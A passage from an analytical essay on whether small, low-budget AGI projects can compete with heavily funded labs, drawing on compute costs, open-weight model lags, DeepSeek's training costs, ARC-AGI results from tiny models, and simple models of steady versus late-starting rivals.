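| ELF OpenGo (2018) | A team at Facebook | 2,000 graphics chips for about two weeks | $2 million |
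| KataGo (2019) | David Wu, who worked at a trading firm | Fewer than 30 graphics chips for 19 days | $40,000 |

KataGo was the stronger of the two. Under the delay rule, a project with a fiftieth of the money would have to wait 9.6 years for chips to become cheap enough. Wu needed about a year, because he improved the method and DeepMind had already shown that it worked. But some of his improvements used knowledge of Go and would not help a project aiming at general intelligence.

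### Two graphics cards and a thousand dollars

The present boom began with a similarly small purchase. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network now called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest. It misclassified 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained it in less than a week on two video-game graphics cards, which cost about $500 each.

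Other people had paid for most of what made AlexNet possible. The contest used pictures from ImageNet, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had built over several years, paying tens of thousands of online workers to label the pictures. Gamers had paid for the development of the graphics cards. Yann LeCun had used the same type of network to read handwritten digits in 1989, but it took 23 more years of cheaper computing, and a much larger set of pictures, before such networks clearly beat other methods. AlexNet was cheap by today's standards, but it succeeded largely because it was bigger than its predecessors.

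Eight people, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, lets a network pick out the words relevant to the one it is processing. Three researchers had introduced a form of attention in Montreal in 2014. Training the larger of the transformer's two main versions took three and a half days on eight graphics chips, or 672 chip-hours, which would have cost about $1,000 to rent. That figure covers only the final run, and the team could also try many variants on computers Google already owned.

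The first transformer translated sentences somewhat better than older programs did, with less compute. Nobody could tell from this that the same design would learn to write essays and software. That became clear as companies spent more and more on training much larger models.

| System | Year | Named authors | Training compute (operations) | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 | 5 × 10^17 | Two $500 cards for a week |
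| Transformer | 2017 | 8 | 2 × 10^19 | About $1,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 | 3 × 10^23 | About $4.6 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | More than 200 | 2 × 10^25 | More than $100 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | None | 5 × 10^26 | Not published |

Epoch AI estimated the compute figures for the last two models and calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative. If that figure is right, training compute grew a billionfold in 13 years.

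These examples make cheap prototypes look more promising than they are, because all of them led to successful systems. EURISKO also won tournaments on a tiny budget, but Lenat then spent almost 40 years on Cyc without getting the result he wanted. A funder who sees a cheap prototype working can't yet tell whether it will lead to a successful larger system, as the transformer did, and much of the later money is spent finding out.

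### What the leading companies spend

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, and more than half of that went on compute, according to the company's filing for a stock-market listing, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic blamed its operating loss for the quarter mainly on short-term compute contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. It has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and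 infrastructure.

Some of this spending is on chips to answer customers' questions, not on research. But Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026.

### Most research compute goes on experiments

When people quote the cost of a model, they usually mean the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that cost with the rest of three companies' spending on research compute. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier estimate for 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they used filings from the two firms' stock-market listings and estimated the cost of the final runs from the compute each model needed.

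| Company | Research compute over a year | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The companies spent the rest on testing ideas at various sizes, generating training data and training models they never released. The final run can even get cheaper while the whole effort gets more expensive. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for the final run of the earlier GPT-4.5, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole.

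A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can see what worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on a rough estimate for one family of video models, and it falls to about 12% without them. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but Z.ai and MiniMax still paid for a lot of experiments despite following others.

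### Improvements that small experiments miss

If most of the money goes on experiments, it matters whether cheap ones are enough. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over LSTM networks, which grows with compute, was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. A team that compared the two only on small models would have underestimated this advantage.

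The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the growing advantage was already visible at that size. A small team with little compute can therefore still train models of several small sizes and look at the trend, as Hsu did with Belle's rating.

Trends from small models can also mislead. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Later work found that the rule gave too little compute to text, partly because it was based on models that were too small. In the range OpenAI had tested, the wrong rule worked almost as well as the right one, so the researchers could not have noticed the mistake from their results. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find a better rule and used it to train Chinchilla, which outperformed a DeepMind model four times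 its size trained with the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction had made training 3.7 times as efficient by 2023.

Small tests can also be too optimistic. Gundlach and colleagues measured savings for individual improvements that multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold saving. A team that can afford only separate tests would expect almost three times the actual saving.

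Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, the rules for scaling them up and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This weakens the idea that breakthroughs come from poorly funded outsiders. The transformer team had only eight people, but they had the resources of a large company. A similar group without Google's computers might have had the same idea but been unable to test it properly, although the Montreal researchers who introduced attention did so at a university.

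### How far behind are cheaper models?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anybody can download. Many come from companies with much less compute than the leaders, so their lag behind the best models gives a rough idea of how much a smaller budget delays a project.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight models on December 3, 2026 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Two other estimates cover only cybersecurity. One is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The other is by the UK's AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis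 finds* (2026).

| What the comparison used | Lag |
|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI's index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

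These lags are far shorter than the delay rule implies. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, and Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used about an eleventh as much compute. Chips would have taken about six years to become eleven times cheaper. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and the uncertainty in both scores is larger than the gap between them, but no plausible correction would account for the difference between six months and six years.

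This result may not apply to all small projects. The lag depends on more than money, since Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world and its open-weight model is further behind than Moonshot's. The poorer companies also aren't poor by ordinary standards. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, almost 30 times the average annual budget of Cyc. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the best ones within a year, so somebody with a few thousand dollars can run a good model. Training one from scratch costs far more.

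These estimates may also understate the lags. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have had models with the same scores earlier without releasing them. Open-weight models have tended to be roughly 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public tests, perhaps because developers train for the public ones.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

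### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million included

The best-known claim about cheap AI is that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, for $5.6 million. Anthropic now spends that much on compute in about 75 minutes. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

The calculation is sound, but it covers only the final run. DeepSeek's report says the calculation excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also leaves out pay for the roughly 200 people named in the report. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek would have spent about $25 million to $58 million on research compute for V3.

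In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built from V3. It later put the cost of the extra training at $294,000, which again excludes the experiments and the cost of V3 itself. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history. Attributing all of that to one model would be just as misleading, because the chips also served other purposes and kept some of their value.

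A rival using DeepSeek's published instructions might repeat its work for about $6 million. A project that had to work everything out for itself, as DeepSeek partly did, would need many times more.

### How much do followers gain from the leaders?

R1 came out about four months after OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much compute as o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Some of this speed came from knowing that the approach worked. In biology, a small academic team nearly matched AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, although DeepMind had at first published few details.

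Followers can also train their models on answers from the leaders' models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, and says one of them, MiniMax, collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI thinks the exchanges may have contained 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while about 4 billion were enough to pass on much of R1's ability to other models.

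The savings from distillation are hard to measure. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best other open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of its training method. Small student models also lose some of the teacher's abilities. R1, a teacher model, solved 80% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition. Its student with 32 billion parameters solved 73%, and its student with 1.5 billion solved 29%.

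Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold, and that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete for first place. Rich companies also copy from what poorer ones publish, and they pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

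Brookings argues that distillation can't fully explain how Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series as K3.1 Pro, came so close to the best American models. It gives more credit to the talent and money going into Chinese AI. That seems plausible, since a model trained only to imitate another is unlikely to overtake it, and labs following the leaders still have to run large experiments of their own.

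A follower's timeline depends on whether the leader shares its system. If a leader reached AGI and sold access to it, a well-funded follower might reach it too within a year. If the leader kept the system to itself, the follower would lose the examples to train on, though it might still know that AGI was possible.

### New laboratories with other designs

Since 2024, investors have put large sums into laboratories that want to move beyond today's language models. Several of their founders made the earlier breakthroughs. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, Li started World Labs, LeCun started AMI Labs, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, started Ineffable Intelligence.

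| Laboratory | Founded | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Not published | $3 billion by April 2025 |
| World Labs | 2024 | Models of three-dimensional space | About $1.2 billion by February 2026 |
| Ndea | 2025 | Neural networks that guide a search for short programs | Not published |
| AMI Labs | 2025 | Models that predict how a scene will change, ignoring unimportant detail | About $1 billion by March 2026 |
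| Ineffable Intelligence | 2025 | Learning by trial and error instead of from human text | About $1 billion in 2026 |
| Flapping Airplanes | 2025 | Learning from far less data | $180 million by January 2026 |

They have had little time to produce results. World Labs sells a program that turns text or pictures into three-dimensional scenes. Safe Superintelligence released no model in its first year and a half. LeCun's approach has some earlier evidence from his time at Meta. In 2025 a team there trained a model on more than a million hours of video, then needed only 62 hours of robot recordings to get a robot arm to pick up and move unfamiliar objects. None of the six has a model near the top of the general rankings.

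These budgets are far larger than those of Cyc or NARS, but small compared with those of the leading companies. The $180 million that Flapping Airplanes raised would pay for 900 researcher-years at $200,000 each, nearly the total for the Fifth Generation project. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would cover Anthropic's compute bill for about four weeks.

Whether that is enough depends on whether their ideas work at a small scale. One encouraging example comes from outside these laboratories. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, trained a network with only 7 million parameters to solve visual puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI, in which the solver must work out a new rule from a few examples. It solved 45% of the puzzles in the first version of the test, more than several large language models of the time, and the training cost less than $500. The network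 can only solve the kinds of puzzles it was trained on. Nobody has shown that the method works for general intelligence, and testing that would take a much larger budget.

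## The arguments that slow, steady work can succeed

The new laboratories can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on unusual designs. A project with five or ten people mostly has time, and its supporters give five main reasons why that may be enough. All five have some truth in them, but some are better reasons to fund research in general than to back one small project.

### Waiting is cheap

Sometimes the quickest way to finish a long calculation is to put off starting it. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, a group of astronomers, worked this out in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). If a calculation would take C years on the computers a project can afford now, and the project waits t years before buying them, it finishes after

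t + C × 2^(−t/D)

years, where D is the price halving time. The total is smallest if the project starts when the calculation would take D/ln 2 years. That was 26 months at the rate the astronomers assumed, and it is about 2.5 years with today's D of 1.7. With a ten-year calculation, a project should therefore wait 3.4 years and then compute for 2.5, which saves about four years on the same hardware budget.

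Models and tools improve too, and small projects often get them free. In the yearly ARC Prize contest, programs have to solve ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the visual puzzle test ARC-AGI, on limited hardware and without the internet. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 winner solved 24% of the hidden puzzles. A year later, the best entry solved 91% and four teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

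At least some of this improvement came from work the entrants hadn't paid for. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard after twelve hours on four modest Nvidia chips. It used an open language model with 176 billion parameters from Qwen, a series made by the Chinese company Alibaba. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), another paper on the test, thanks both Qwen and the 2025 winners for releasing their models and code. A team that had done no work that year could have started from the same releases.

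The main objection is that everyone else could do the same. The 2026 contests drew 8,466 teams. A cost advantage can also shrink when a rival cuts its prices. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a model with 150 million parameters that solved 29.5% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI. It was 57 times cheaper to run than the lowest setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 34.2%. OpenAI then cut its price by 80%, which reduced the advantage to 11 times.

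Waiting therefore brings a project's own date closer without improving its position against rivals. A project with staff must also pay them while it waits. Five researchers at $200,000 a year each cost $3.4 million over the 3.4 years in the example, so they need useful work in the meantime.

### A few people may find the missing ideas

John Carmack, a games programmer who started the AGI company Keen Technologies in 2022 with $20 million, has argued in interviews that the code for AGI may be short enough for one person to write. He thinks AGI needs only a handful of insights that nobody has had yet. Many of the researchers at AGI-09 held a similar view. If they are right, the number of people a project employs matters less than whether the right person can afford to keep working.

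Chollet and colleagues, who run the ARC Prize, also wrote in January 2026 that AGI needed new ideas, such as a way to separate knowledge from reasoning. But they thought high scores on their own puzzles had become mostly a matter of engineering, and that only solving the puzzles efficiently still needed new science. Their view about high scores held up well, since four teams passed 85% before the end of the year.

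There is some statistical evidence that small teams have more original ideas. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They gave each one a disruption score based on later work that cites it or anything in its reference list. If *i* later papers cite only the paper, *j* cite both the paper and its references, and *k* cite only the references, the score is

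(i − j) / (i + j + k)

If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both the new paper and its references, and two cite only the references, the score is 0.4. A high score means that people cite the paper instead of the work it built on. Papers by one person were about as likely to be highly cited as papers by teams of five, but 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive 5%.

Later work makes this difference look much smaller. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, note that a longer reference list gives later papers more chances to cite something on it. This raises *j* and *k* and so lowers the score, however original the paper is. After allowing for this and other factors, they found that team size had very little effect, and that beyond about eight authors larger teams scored slightly higher. Holst, Algaba and colleagues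 (2024) found another flaw while checking a claim that science had become less disruptive over time. If a database has no references for a paper, *j* and *k* are zero, and a single citation gives it a perfect score. Solo papers would therefore look too disruptive if databases lose their references more often than those of team papers.

Even the original result is of little use for judging the effect of budgets, because it is based on the number of names on a paper and not on the computers they used. The study also doesn't address working slowly.

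A good idea may also go unproven for a long time without expensive equipment. Wu and colleagues' examples of papers that developed existing ideas include a 1995 report of an experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that Einstein had predicted 70 years earlier with only pen and paper. Confirming his prediction required lasers and extreme cooling. In AI, the transformer's advantage likewise grew with compute.

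### What very small models have achieved

The best recent evidence that cheap ideas can work comes from tiny networks that solve puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's 7-million-parameter network, TRM, goes over the same puzzle many times. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes, updates the notes six times, revises the answer, and repeats the cycle. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that a deeper network did worse. On hard Sudoku puzzles, four layers with fewer repetitions solved 79.5%, while two layers solved 87.4%. With only 1,000 original puzzles to learn from, the deeper network probably memorised too much. A company that usually improves its models by making them bigger might well have missed this.

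Several other groups have obtained similar scores with little money. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, has 76,000 parameters and is trained from scratch on each puzzle alone. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer on one consumer graphics card. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) replaced TRM's separate answer and notes with a single memory, parts of which change quickly and parts slowly. Case and Danger's program AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network and searches for the shortest set of rules that explains a puzzle's examples.

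| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% | 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer card |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% | About 3 days on four H100 chips |
| Vakde's transformer | Small | 44% | 7% | 1.5 hours on one consumer card |
| Glass and colleagues' model | About the same as TRM | 50% | 8% | Not published |
| *BDH-CQ* | 150 million | 29.5% | Not published | 0.85 seconds per puzzle on one H200 chip, after training |
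| AlexNot | None | Not published | 13% | $0.000035 per puzzle |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, most of them public, so small differences mean little. But each of Vakde's experiments cost only 67 cents, so a day of a researcher's salary would pay for more than a thousand of them. By comparison, in late 2025 a program built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 54% of ARC-AGI-2 at $31 per puzzle.

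These models can do very little else. TRM gives one fixed answer to each question, so it can't hold a conversation or write a story. The version that did best at Sudoku solved none of the hard mazes. TRM also learns a separate code for every ARC-AGI puzzle, so it needs more training before it can try a new one.

Progress on ARC-AGI-2, the harder test, was slow while the networks stayed this small. A year after TRM, Glass and colleagues gained only half a percentage point. They mention a similar model with twice as many layers and twice as much training that reached 16%. Faisal reports 36% for a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch. Better methods may explain some of these gains, but the results suggest that even this idea needs more scale to reach its potential.

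Small teams got much further by adapting models that other people had trained. Nvidia says its two researchers won the 2025 contest by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters, and Frieder's much larger Qwen model reached 87% a year later. The same approach worked on ARC-AGI-3, where a program has to explore small video games without knowing the rules or the goal. Frieder's entry scored 76% on the public leaderboard after nine hours on one graphics card. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, at a cost of $26,000.

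That comparison favours the small project, because the two systems played different games and Frieder's was built for the contest, while GPT-6 Astra can do thousands of other things. Frieder also credits the score to many design and training choices that worked well together, which doesn't fit Carmack's picture of a few decisive insights. This doesn't refute Carmack, because passing a contest isn't the same as reaching AGI, but it does suggest that a small team should expect more from spillover than from doing everything itself.

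### Many small projects can search better than one large one

Nobody knows which design will lead to AGI, so it seems unwise to spend everything on one. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) argues that research programmes should explore alternatives while also exploiting the methods that work now. It credits this mixture with every earlier change of direction in AI, and notes that US government grants supported alternative methods long before anybody knew which would succeed.

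Suppose 20 designs are possible and only one can succeed. One large project that tries them in random order and spends a year on each succeeds after 10.5 years on average. If funders instead divide the same money equally among 20 projects with one design each, the project with the right design needs 20^λ years, which is about 4.5 years at λ = 0.5 and 20 years at λ = 1. Dividing the money is faster if λ is below about 0.78.

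If the large project can recognise and reject each wrong design after a tenth of a year, it succeeds after about two years on average, which is faster than the 20 small projects at λ = 0.5. A large company can also set up 20 small teams and move people to whichever is doing best. Separate projects are most useful when early results are misleading, or when a single manager would reject the right design because it looks odd.

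Variety can help even if no single design wins. AlexNot solved 13% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. When Case and Danger combined it with the 2025 winner's neural network, the combination scored 32% on the contest leaderboard, compared with the winner's 24%. The puzzle sets and conditions were not identical, but the gain probably came partly from each program solving puzzles the other couldn't. AlexNot's creators have shown that symbolic methods can still contribute, though they don't want AI to go back to using only those methods.

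These arguments strongly support funding many projects but only weakly support any particular one. In the example with 20 designs, each small project has a 5% chance of having the right one, and the other 19 never finish. Jensen and colleagues present six directions for AI, including hybrids of neural networks and symbolic rules, as possible but not necessarily likely. Similarly, the ARC Prize's organisers got four open solutions that passed 85%, while most of the thousands of teams won nothing. A donor who doesn't mind which team builds AGI can be happy with those odds, but the members of any one team have less reason to be.

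### Results can accumulate over decades

Allen Newell, one of Soar's founders, argued for keeping to one design in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973). He complained that psychologists ran clever experiments on small questions whose answers never added up to an understanding of the mind. He wanted researchers to build complete models, so that each new finding had to fit with everything the model already did. A project that keeps one design for 40 years can build on its old results, whereas a company that replaces its system every few years may have to solve some problems again.

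Faster computers could make these results less valuable. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but progress levelled off, and general methods of search and learning overtook these programs by using much more compute. If this pattern continues, a project that writes knowledge by hand will later have to discard it.

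The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that human ingenuity had moved into the design of networks and the preparation of training data. For example, image-recognition networks work well partly because their designers built in the fact that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture.

People who accept Sutton's lesson also disagree about what it implies. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that language models were a good example of it, because they learn from what people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied that training on human text is a practical substitute for evolution, which gives animals a head start before they learn anything. The lesson is therefore more useful for explaining why past approaches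 failed than for predicting which one will succeed next.

AlexNot is a small exception, since it relies on hand-written pattern-matchers and is extremely cheap. But no purely symbolic system has come near the best scores on ARC-AGI-2. A steady project can include some built-in knowledge, but it should prefer a design that, like Soar's, can benefit from more compute or a better language model.

Accumulated results also have to be correct, and outside researchers are good at finding mistakes. TRM's predecessor used two networks, one fast and one slow, which its inventors compared to processing in the brain. Within about two months, the ARC Prize team tested the parts separately. The two-speed design raised the score only from 36% to 39%, while training the model to correct its answer repeatedly raised it from 19% to 39%. Later, Glass and colleagues found an error in TRM's training data. Its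 code made extra mazes by rotating the originals along with their solutions, but a maze can have several shortest routes and the test accepts only one. With correct solutions and a few other changes to the training, TRM's score rose from 85% to 94.5%.

These corrections were possible because the models were public and cheap to run. The corrections also weaken the case for a single long-lived project, because published results can accumulate across a field. The 2025 ARC Prize winners built on an entry from the year before, and other teams then built on the winners' work, without any of those teams having to survive for 40 years.

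Public tests become less useful over time, though. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, laboratories now tune their systems to ARC's particular logic. Scores also depend on the software used with a model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning between moves, and 70% without it. A project that lasts for decades will need new tests every few years, preferably set and run by somebody else.

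### Freedom from deadlines

When Ilya Sutskever and his co-founders announced Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they said its business model would protect its research from short-term commercial pressure. Small projects often claim the same advantage. Geoffrey Hinton and a few others kept working on neural networks through years when most AI researchers thought the approach was a dead end, and a company that had to show a profit every quarter would probably have stopped.

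The best evidence for this argument comes from biology. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly successful scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute funds scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failures. Its scientists published almost twice as many papers that were among the most cited 1%. They also published more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as you would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

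The institute chooses its scientists very carefully, and statistical matching may not remove all the differences between them and other scientists. It also funds them generously, so the study is better evidence for patience than for small budgets. Safe Superintelligence is also free of deadlines, and it has $3 billion.

But a deadline also forces people to ask whether they should stop. Cyc survived the failure of its larger plan because customers kept paying for its useful database software. A project funded by a founder's savings or a loyal donor may face even less pressure. The institute's scientists did face a review after each five-year term. An AGI project could copy this with several years of secure funding, followed by an outside test agreed in advance. That would leave enough time for unfashionable work and still give the funder a reason to stop if the design isn't improving.

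### A steady project and a large rival that starts later

A simple model with illustrative inputs can combine several of these arguments. A steady project employs ten people and produces one unit of results a year. After 30 years, a rival with a hundred times the staff starts work on the same design. The rival produces 100^λ units a year, which is 3.2 units at λ = 0.25, 10 at λ = 0.5 and 100 at λ = 1. Each project can use a share *s* of the other's results until the other finishes. The steady project closes after 60 years if it hasn't finished.

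The rival's own results catch up with the steady project's own results in year

30 × 100^λ / (100^λ − 1)

which is year 43.9 at λ = 0.25, 33.3 at λ = 0.5 and 30.3 at λ = 1. At that moment, each project has its own results plus a share *s* of an equal amount from the other. The steady project therefore finishes first only if AGI needs fewer units than 1 + *s* times that year.

The table shows where the steady project finishes and in which year, with the rival's year in brackets.

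| Units needed | Share of results exchanged | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | First, 40 (43) | Second, 40 (34) | Second, 40 (30) |
| 40 | A tenth | First, 38 (41) | Second, 36 (34) | Second, 36 (30) |
| 40 | Half | First, 34 (37) | First, 32 (32) | First, 30 (30) |
| 80 | None | Never (55) | Never (38) | Never (31) |
| 80 | A tenth | Never (54) | Never (38) | Never (31) |
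| 80 | Half | Second, 52 (48) | Second, 49 (36) | Second, 48 (31) |

When AGI needs 40 units, the steady project has done three-quarters of the work before the rival appears, but at λ = 0.5 it still loses unless the two share a lot of their results. To win without any sharing, it would have to be within 3.3 years of finishing when the rival starts. At λ = 1, it would have to be less than four months from finishing. Even when the projects share half their results, the steady one wins by only about nine months at λ = 0.5 and by less than three weeks at λ = 1.

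When AGI needs 80 units, the steady project can't finish first at any of these values. Whether it finishes at all depends almost entirely on spillover and on how long its money lasts. If it received half of the rival's results, it would finish around year 50. If it received a tenth, it would need until about year 72, but it would close around year 60.

The exchange may also be one-sided, because a small academic project usually publishes its results and a large company may not. Suppose that AGI needs 40 units, λ is 0.5 and the rival uses half of the steady project's results but shares none of its own. The steady project then finishes in year 40, almost eight years after the rival, instead of nine months before it.
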